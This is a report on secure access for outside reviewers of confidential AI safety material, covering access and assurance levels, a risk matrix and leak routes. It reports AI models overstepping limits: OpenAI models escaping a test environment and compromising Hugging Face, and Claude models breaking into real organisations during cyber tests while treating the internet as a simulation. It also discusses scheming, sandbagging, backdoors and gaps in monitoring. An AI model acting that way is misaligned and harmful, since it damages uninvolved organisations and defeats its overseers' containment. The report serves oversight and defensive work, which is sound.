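# Secure access for outside reviewers of confidential AI safety material

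## What outside reviewers inspect, and why it is kept confidential

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models. They also hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe, and they publish only part of it. An outside reviewer is a person or organisation, other than the developer and its employees, that inspects this evidence or tests the models directly. Secure access means the arrangements that let a reviewer do this without the unpublished material leaking.

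A model of this kind gets its behaviour from training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Most of the newest models also write out their working before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and customers often get only a summary of it or nothing at all. An agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps.

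Developers also write documents about risk. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and describes the protections Anthropic will keep in place for such models. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for some purpose, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. A risk report, as Anthropic uses the term, describes a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the protections in force, and estimates the overall risk. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed.

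### The parties

Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen outside review organisations worldwide. Several are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what agents can do on their own, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model covertly pursuing goals its developers do not want. It announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose). Consultancies have begun to join these groups, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture.

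The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists both as partners. Regulators are a separate group because they rely on legal powers rather than a developer's invitation. The European Commission, for instance, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models.

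The law has also started to push developers towards private reviewers. A company that signs the EU's AI code of practice commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its models. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

### What the companies keep back

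Outside reviewers may inspect unredacted risk reports. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had read an Anthropic report for a previous review, including five passages that the company left out of the public version. For the new review, Anthropic also provided a private supplement containing an internal critique of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

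Agent transcripts are longer and rawer. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines a transcript as the log of an agent's work on a task, made up of the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, and each tool call and its output. In 2025 OpenAI gave records of its test runs to outside assessors before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

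Monitoring logs record the daily activity of people and AI systems inside the company. Anthropic aims to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious conduct by staff or AI systems. Such a collection would be very useful to both reviewers and spies.

Unreleased checkpoints are models not available to the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the most capable models they were then using internally and see the models' raw chains of thought. A developer can cut off a reviewer's access to a checkpoint, but it cannot take back stolen weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5 confidential, though it has published those of gpt-oss.

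Reviewers also look at what employees know. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and wrote in its risk report that none of them believed the model met that threshold. Five had at first given answers other than "unlikely", and the company went back to them. METR learned only through private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied largely on evidence from outside the report.

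Companies keep this material confidential partly because much of it is commercially valuable. Anthropic removes details of its training methods from its risk reports. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) notes that large quantities of raw chains of thought would help a competitor train an imitation of the model, and that a valuable algorithmic detail may fit into a few sentences. Companies also want to prevent misuse. A full description of a safeguard helps an attacker get round it, and a hostile group that stole a model's weights could run it with no one watching. Each reviewer who receives the material adds to the risk of a leak.

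Reviewers also need to keep their unpublished test sets confidential, because a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat the developer's and the reviewer's needs for confidentiality as a single problem, which they call mutual privacy.

### What developers want from outside assessment

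The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes for bringing in outsiders: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. A reviewer may re-run the company's tests or ask whether a test measures what the company thinks it measures (a quiz about pathogens may show only general knowledge of microbiology). A reviewer may also check the safety case, which is the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. OpenAI asked for confirmation with gpt-oss, which it had retrained to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders have the computing resources to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its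 reasons for rejecting the others.

In reviews for robustness, outsiders test the same safety claims with their own methods, which include trying to break the safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise the company lacks. For example, a company short of biosecurity specialists might bring some in to design a test. This work does not independently check any safety claim.

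The three purposes call for different amounts of access. Confirmation can rely largely on documents and results, while robustness usually takes long hands-on work with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, which gives the developers' view, holds that reviewers should get only the minimum information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. It presents this as a description of current practice, not as a standard. The Forum concedes that documentation "represents intended designs rather than operational implementations", so a reviewer who reads an excellent safety case learns what the company means to do but may know little about what happens when something goes wrong.

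### Outside testing up to 2025

Until 2025, few reviewers saw any of the private records described above. In a typical engagement, the reviewer signed a confidentiality agreement, and shortly before release the developer gave them remote access to a near-final checkpoint. The reviewer sent it questions and tasks, scored the responses, and wrote a report. The developer could then read the report and object before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to such queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

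The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published define confidential information to include anything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the agreement itself. Reviewers may publish only with written approval. OpenAI sometimes gave reviewers more than basic access to the model. For GPT-5, several organisations could read the raw chain of thought, and teams testing for cyber and biological risk worked with versions of the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI also offered to pay reviewers regardless of their findings.

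Outside reviewers still get little time. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, one fewer than its agreement provided, and it reduced the scope of its work. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days, NPR reported.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm well before release, unlike products such as cars and toys, which become dangerous when customers get hold of them. Someone may steal the weights as soon as they exist, an employee may misuse the model in secret, or agents at work inside the company may pursue goals that nobody gave them, perhaps even during training. Testing a model only after months of internal use does not address these risks. METR regards pre-release tests as probably necessary but insufficient,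 and asked for earlier testing, better internal monitoring and more openness about company procedures. AISI has also described a fuller scheme, with tests at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training overtakes the previous best or when a released one gains new tools.

Outside reviewers also could not see how company procedures worked in practice. A reviewer working remotely cannot tell whether the company's monitors notice a misbehaving agent, whether anybody reads the alerts, or whether the limits on what agents may do hold. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues treat the episode as a consequence of this gap, because such weaknesses in monitoring and containment had received no meaningful independent scrutiny.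 Apollo Research says that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Apollo has a stake in that argument, since it intends to carry out the deeper reviews it recommends. It is also possible that an outsider with better access would not have prevented the break-in. One encouraging sign is that a METR employee who spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

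### Six ways of giving access

Suppose a developer claims that at no point in training did its model game its tests in pursuit of a hidden goal. The evidence lies in training records that the company will not show to the public, and certainly not to its rivals. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can get round this by examining the records and reporting only the conclusion. Developers and reviewers have six main ways to set that up, and they can combine them:

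- In a supervised reading room, reviewers read restricted documents on the spot and take nothing away.
- A clean team, which works apart from everyone else involved, sees the raw material and passes on only agreed conclusions.
- Reviewers with security clearances, whom a government has vetted to see classified information, examine material too sensitive for anyone else, such as tests of weapons knowledge.
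- Structured access lets reviewers run chosen operations on a model through a controlled interface while the weights stay with the developer.
- Disclosure to regulators puts the material in the hands of a public authority, which has legal powers and its own duties of secrecy.
- Embedded reviewers work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems or staff, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to allow.

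Each can be judged by how much it lets a reviewer learn for a given amount of added risk and cost. In one of Apollo Research's proposals, a reviewer who wants to know whether training rewarded deceptive reasoning writes instructions for an AI grader. The developer runs the grader over its training data and sends back only the scores, which reveals very little. But the instructions have to fit the quirks of the particular training run, and Apollo acknowledges that getting them right will almost certainly require seeing some of the raw data. It therefore suggests that the developer release a few examples, such as those that score highest or those on which different graders disagree most.

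## Matching each safety claim to the evidence a reviewer needs

Before choosing among these six arrangements, the developer and the reviewer need to write down the claim under review, because it determines what the reviewer has to see. The claim should be precise enough that evidence could prove it wrong. "Our model is safe" is too vague to check, but "The model we released on 3 March, with its safeguards switched off, gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon" can be checked, because one transcript of the model giving such help would refute it. They can then list the least material that could confirm or refute the claim, and the developer can keep the rest confidential.

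Refuting a claim usually takes less material than confirming it. A thousand harmless transcripts are consistent with the claim about novices, but it may be that nobody asked the right question. Claims containing "all" or "never" are especially hard to confirm, since the reviewer must rule out exceptions outside what the developer chose to show.

To be usable, a safety claim also has to name the versions, settings and dates it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Miles Brundage and more than forty co-authors, uses the term "abstraction error" for a review that is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. For example, a reviewer may test the flagship model while the company runs a riskier version internally. Or the reviewer may test the right model, but a week later the developer loosens a filter or connects a new tool.

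### What each kind of access lets a reviewer test

The argument that reviewers need more than black-box access (querying the model and reading its answers) predates the current frameworks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) surveys the research on testing methods and describes the weaknesses of black-box testing. Reviewers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they choose them by hunch and miss rare failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A reviewer who sees only the final answer also cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

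White-box access gives reviewers stronger tools. Gradients show how a small change in an input or an internal number would change the output, so reviewers can use them to search systematically by computer for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can bring back abilities that safety training had only hidden. Reviewers can also study activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to an answer. For example, to test the claim that a chatbot does not pander to its users' politics, a reviewer with black-box access can only look for pandering in conversations. Access to activations also lets the reviewer check whether the model represents the user's politics internally at all. If it does not, the claim is much better supported.

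Casper and colleagues also defined "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, documents, training data and internal test results around a model. This includes much confidential safety material. Such access helps reviewers trace problems to their source. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

Much of the evidence for white-box methods came from image models and language models whose weights academics could download. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals were still imperfect. Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside reviewers had apparently still not tried white-box access on a closed model.

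### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, and combine the three into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Query several checkpoints, including one without safety training; read the chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Fine-tune on the reviewer's own data; change how the model selects words; see word probabilities and the filters' responses | See and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards a goal the reviewer defines; test the filters separately |
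| Information | Standing instructions to the model; topics included in and excluded from training; the developer's assertions about its own tests; a description of the safeguards | Detailed test methods; tool configurations and settings | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
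| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Outside reviewers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, less time than even AL1 requires. With three weeks or less, reviewers can usually run existing tests and basic prompts but cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. During a longer review, the developer may keep changing the model, so the reviewer may end up testing a version too different from the one released.

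Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach. But they worked from public information, and some companies may already give more access in private.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, adopted the three levels for a project that Google supported. After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, listed seven types of access:

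- querying the model and reading its outputs
- reading its internals
- changing its internals
- its configuration, such as its standing instructions
- training and evaluation data
- the tools and outside systems connected to it
- the computing infrastructure it runs on

They then rated the security risks of each. The list is useful for drawing up a request because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them. A reviewer who wants to study activations doesn't need to be able to alter the model.

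Papers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both at AL2. Both groups treat fine-tuning as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues reserved it for white-box access. An agreement that promises "AL2 access" is therefore ambiguous, and the parties should instead list the items the reviewer can access.

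### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what the reviewer receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence the result deserves. AALs cover the whole company as well as the model. Like access levels, AALs are cumulative.

| Level | Time | Evidence | What the reviewer still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model; chain of thought; filters that can be switched off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | The company's account of its training and practices is true |
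| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the reviewer |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one of the reviewers is honest and competent |
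| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers never thought of |

After an AAL-1 review, a reviewer might report finding no evidence in three weeks that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 reviewer could report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Reviewers at both levels can catch mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives them.

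Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 review would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 review $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from deeper reviews.

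### How much deeper access improves a review

These frameworks assume that a reviewer who sees more will judge better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effect of seeing more in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for reviewers. They varied each probe's depth of access to the model under review, the number of queries or transcripts it received, and its size, which represented the reviewer's computing power. They then scored the probes on three tasks.

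The fairness task used 1,650 small models trained to make yes-or-no predictions, and the probe had to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the reviewer mainly needs enough of them.

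In the manipulation task, a probe sent a query to one of 1,500 small models, and a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. The score rose by 0.08 on average when they also saw the raw number behind the answer, by another 0.06 with the layer of the network nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

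For lie detection, the researchers used four language models with published weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts only partly made up for a lack of access to internal layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with one layer and 100 transcripts. Probes with one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

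Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, so a developer that refuses access to its model might offer more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. For example, a reviewer may miss a backdoor from the outside even with the full training data. The experiments support each view on different tasks. More queries largely replaced access in the fairness task, but they did not help against manipulation when the reviewer saw only final answers. A remote reviewer who suspects the developer of swapping answers therefore has good reason to insist on seeing more than the outputs.

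The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The training examples came from models instructed to deceive, whereas in one of the new tests a model pretended not to know something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts often lowered scores on the new kinds of lie, probably because the probes had learned quirks of their training examples.

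The study's numbers are a poor guide to a real review. The researchers had full access and knew the right answers, which let them train the probes. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which probably overstates performance. A better method might achieve more with the same access. The study also did not test document review, log searches or interviews, so its results provide little evidence about claims that concern the company's conduct.

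### Three claims worked through

The claim "our monitors cover all internal use" is false if any internal use is unmonitored, such as when a research team runs an unreleased checkpoint on its own machines. Testing the model would not reveal this gap. The reviewer needs one list of every session in which a model ran inside the company and another of the sessions that the monitors recorded. Any session missing from the second list refutes the claim. The comparison requires only times and machine identifiers, so the developer can keep the contents of the sessions private.

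The developer compiles the first list, and a team that forgot to connect its system to the monitors may also have forgotten to report it. The reviewer therefore needs a record kept for another purpose, such as a log of which computing jobs ran on which chips. Checking such records is technically hard, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and reviewers at the lower levels will probably have to take statements about computing use on trust. At AAL-2 they can check samples but may still miss an undisclosed system.

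A reviewer with AAL-2 access should refuse to confirm a claim that contains the word "all". The reviewer can confirm a narrower claim, for instance that the monitors recorded every session in June on the five systems sampled. Whether the monitors detect bad behaviour in those sessions is a separate claim, and testing it requires staging some bad behaviour.

The table lists this claim alongside two others. None of the published frameworks grades individual claims, so the levels are judgements based on their descriptions.

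| Claim | Evidence | Access level | What a reviewer with less access takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is below our biological-risk threshold" | Tests on a version without safety training and with filters off; chain of thought; fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability; the definition of the threshold; the developer's full test reports | AL2, plus the full reports from AL3; AL3 model access if the release depends on the answer. AAL-2 | With AL1: that the tests brought out everything the model can do, and that it did not underperform on purpose. With the public version only: that a refusal means the model lacks the knowledge |
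| "Our monitors cover all internal use" | A list of internal systems; computing records to check it against; monitoring logs; staff interviews | AL1 to AL3 hardly apply. AAL-2 for a sample, AAL-3 for "all" | With AAL-2: that the list is complete and the sample typical. With AAL-1: that the monitors run as the documents describe |
| "We followed our own framework before release" | The version of the framework in force that day; dated checklists and decision records; records of staff objections; a rerun of some tests; interviews with those who took the decision | Mostly documents and staff, with enough model access to rerun the tests. AAL-2 | With AAL-1: that the paperwork matches what people did. With a public statement only: that the steps took place at all |

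Reviewing the biological claim requires the deepest access to the model, and the reviewer also has to judge whether the threshold is sensible. The reviewer can do most of the work on the framework claim with dated records and a few candid interviews. Interviews matter because a summary can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead, as METR found when it asked Anthropic about the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report.

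### How much access is enough

The rules don't specify what evidence a reviewer needs for each safety claim. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, and AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever is under test. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the code's wording but acknowledge that others may interpret it differently. Hurel and colleagues decline to define "sufficient access".

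Developers have good reasons for favouring the need-to-know limits that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Researchers have worked out hidden details of a commercial model's design from the word probabilities it returned, so even modest access can reveal secrets. A reviewer who works for several rivals may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising reviewers also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release. Hurel and colleagues propose controls that include need-to-know approval and interfaces restricted to the reviewer's task.

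Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument may hold for some claims, as the fairness experiment suggests, but it fails for the claim about monitors.

Evaluators reply that they cannot know in advance what will matter. Under a need-to-know rule, the developer normally decides what is relevant before the reviewer has looked. Casper and colleagues point out that details of how a company built its model can reveal shortcuts that lead reviewers to problems they would not otherwise have looked for. They add that employees may be more likely than reviewers to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

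Goyal and colleagues recount that three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Because the scope was fixed, they could easily have missed an important cause outside those questions.

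The evaluators have the stronger argument, but they don't need to see everything from the start. A reviewer can begin with the least material needed to assess the claim, provided the agreement includes a right to ask for more if the evidence seems inconsistent. The developer can object to a particular request, and an independent mediator can settle the dispute quickly. If the developer still refuses without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the reviewer draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. Reviewers may be reluctant to do this while developers choose their own reviewers, because one who reports a refusal may not be invited back.

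## Working out what outside access could expose

Once the parties agree what the reviewer needs to see, the developer has to do a threat assessment, which means working out what could go wrong with each item. The assessor lists who might want the item, how they could get it through the reviewer, and how much easier that would be than getting it some other way. The comparison matters because employees and contractors can already reach much of the same material.

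No accepted standard exists for assessing what outside access could expose, so the framework that Hurel and colleagues drew up for RUSI is a sensible place to start. It covers private reviewers of closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, but not regulators or police.

### Seven categories of risk

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means training an imitation on a large number of the model's answers.
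- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the company trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor or removing its safety controls.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards with crafted inputs.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out through human or technical error.
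- Credential compromise: someone steals a reviewer's login and uses it.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the review ends, and someone exploits it.

Weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, is treated as a possible result of the other seven categories. The categories overlap. For example, a thief may use a stolen login to copy weights.

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session, but manipulation alters the model for everyone who uses it afterwards. When a reviewer asks to fine-tune a model, the developer can therefore provide a separate copy and delete it after the review, so that no tampering reaches customers.

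Hurel and colleagues also distinguish deliberate attacks, accidents and model misbehaviour. Spies, criminals, competitors and insiders carry out the attacks. Accidents involve no adversary but can do just as much damage. Misbehaviour is conduct the developer did not intend, such as scheming. They concentrate on attacks and accidents, and on what people do to cause them, but misbehaving models played a large part in a run of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026.

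### The Access–Risk Matrix

In their Access–Risk Matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is the main mechanism and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps appreciably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. They use a dash for combinations they consider not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
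|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
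| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings measure how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much it would harm the developer. The table rates the loss of a set of test results and the loss of the weights as "high", but only stolen weights would let a thief run the model.

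The grid shows four patterns. Every type of access carries some risk, even plain querying, which an attacker can use to distil the model or look for weaknesses. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk, while querying and evaluation data carry the least overall. Stolen credentials and accounts left open too long make the other threats worse, so developers need to manage logins carefully whatever the review is about. Different kinds of data also help different attackers. Training data shows how the company built the model, while evaluation data shows what the model can do and where its defences are weak.

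The ratings do not fully support the claim about the lowest risks. Configuration has no "high" rating, while querying and evaluation data have one each. The empty row for connected tools is also suspicious, because elsewhere in the paper the authors link this type of access to stolen credentials. It can include the keys that let a program log in to other systems.

These gaps are understandable given how Hurel and colleagues made the matrix. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, collected comments between sessions, and had participants and other specialists review drafts early in 2026. The 39 experts included people from AI developers, review organisations and cybersecurity. Google supported the project and has its own models to protect. The matrix is a set of informed judgements and does not measure how often outside access leads to a leak. Hurel and colleagues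 call the ratings indicative, note that some of the threats are hypothetical, and point out that companies disclose few incidents. Most of their real examples did not involve reviewers.

A developer can still use the matrix as a checklist. If a reviewer asks to see training data, the training data row lists reconstruction and accidental exposure as the risks to deal with first. The matrix does not cover monitoring logs, decision records or staff interviews, so the developer will have to add rows for them.

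### Routes out through the reviewer

A review adds people, machines and documents through which confidential safety material can leak. The reviewers' laptops and logins deserve attention first, because whoever steals them can see whatever the reviewers can. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens (digital keys that let one program log in to another) belonging to a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to copy large amounts of data from customer databases that the chatbot's users had connected to it. To guard against such theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend a second login step, physical security keys, and an assessment of the reviewer's own security before access begins.

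The closest known case to misuse of a reviewer's login came in April 2026. Anthropic had just given a few dozen organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could find flaws in their own software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a small private online group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that member's credentials and details from an earlier data breach to work out where the model was. It reportedly avoided hacking tasks so nobody would notice.

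Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment but did not confirm the access itself. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had found no breach beyond the vendor. If Bloomberg's account is right, outside access was the cause. It is less clear whether the contractor was an independent reviewer or a supplier that ran tests to order.

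Developers can also forget to close accounts when a review ends. They can give each login an expiry date, work through a checklist when reviewers leave, and search for dormant accounts. Hurel and colleagues cite no case of anyone exploiting a former reviewer's account. Their example is a contractor that left open a folder of guidance for people fine-tuning Anthropic's models, but the cause was a careless setting rather than a forgotten account, and nobody is known to have misused the folder. The risk will grow if reviewers get the longer engagements they are asking for, because a patient intruder can collect more over several months than in a week.

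Reviewers will still remember what they saw after their access expires. Developers want to hire people with their skills, and a reviewer who moves to a rival brings knowledge of what worked and what failed. Hurel and colleagues propose contract terms to protect intellectual property, which may deter someone from copying a method. Such terms are much harder to enforce against a former reviewer who quietly steers a new employer away from an approach that failed elsewhere.

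The reviewer's own network may hold transcripts, test scripts and notes from several developers. The earlier breach that reportedly helped the Mythos group was at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Intruders got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and allegedly took about 4 TB of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Mercor was a supplier, not a safety reviewer, but a review organisation that serves several developers would be a similarly attractive target.

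The worst leak from outside access happened after Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its language model LLaMA in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, although someone presumably uploaded the files on purpose. However, reviewers can do many kinds of testing while the weights stay with the developer.

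The reviewer's report can also help an attacker. It may describe working jailbreaks, weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed, or the kinds of attack the developer fears most. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to disclose such findings. They also suggest requiring reviewers who discover a dangerous ability to tell the developer within a set number of hours.

### When the test environment fails

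Some tests can harm people outside the review. In a common cybersecurity test called capture the flag, a model plays an attacker and tries to retrieve a secret from a made-up target. The test should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If the sandbox has a gap, the model may attack a real target.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three to the test environment of Irregular, an outside firm that creates cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between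 the two companies, and neither company noticed until the search.

The search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, partly because it was gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. The incident dated from January 2026 and had also happened in a test built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no others of similar or greater severity.

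Outside involvement was part of the cause, since the open connection was in Irregular's environment. But Anthropic describes these as tests it regularly runs before release, so Irregular was acting more as a supplier than a reviewer. Anthropic accepts that either company could have caught the error by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs as the tests ran. The victims were organisations that had never agreed to take part. None of Anthropic's own secrets appear to have leaked, because the test machines could not reach its sensitive systems.

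In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Researchers re-ran parts of the most worrying transcript, from Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accident had opened the connection, and the models' misbehaviour made the consequences worse.

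On 4 August, the UK's AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody had misconfigured anything. An outside tester's choice made the incident possible, but a developer running the same test in-house could have made the same choice. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own testing.

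Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that external evaluations had resumed under new rules. These apply to outside organisations that run cyber tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic follows them too:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model. Testers check this before every evaluation.
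- Before the test, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- The instructions state which systems are in scope. They tell the model "You should not access the internet", which remains a clear order even if a connection turns out to be open.
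- An automated monitor watches the test, ends it if the model goes out of scope, and alerts a person.

When a test needs a live connection, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

### Why size matters

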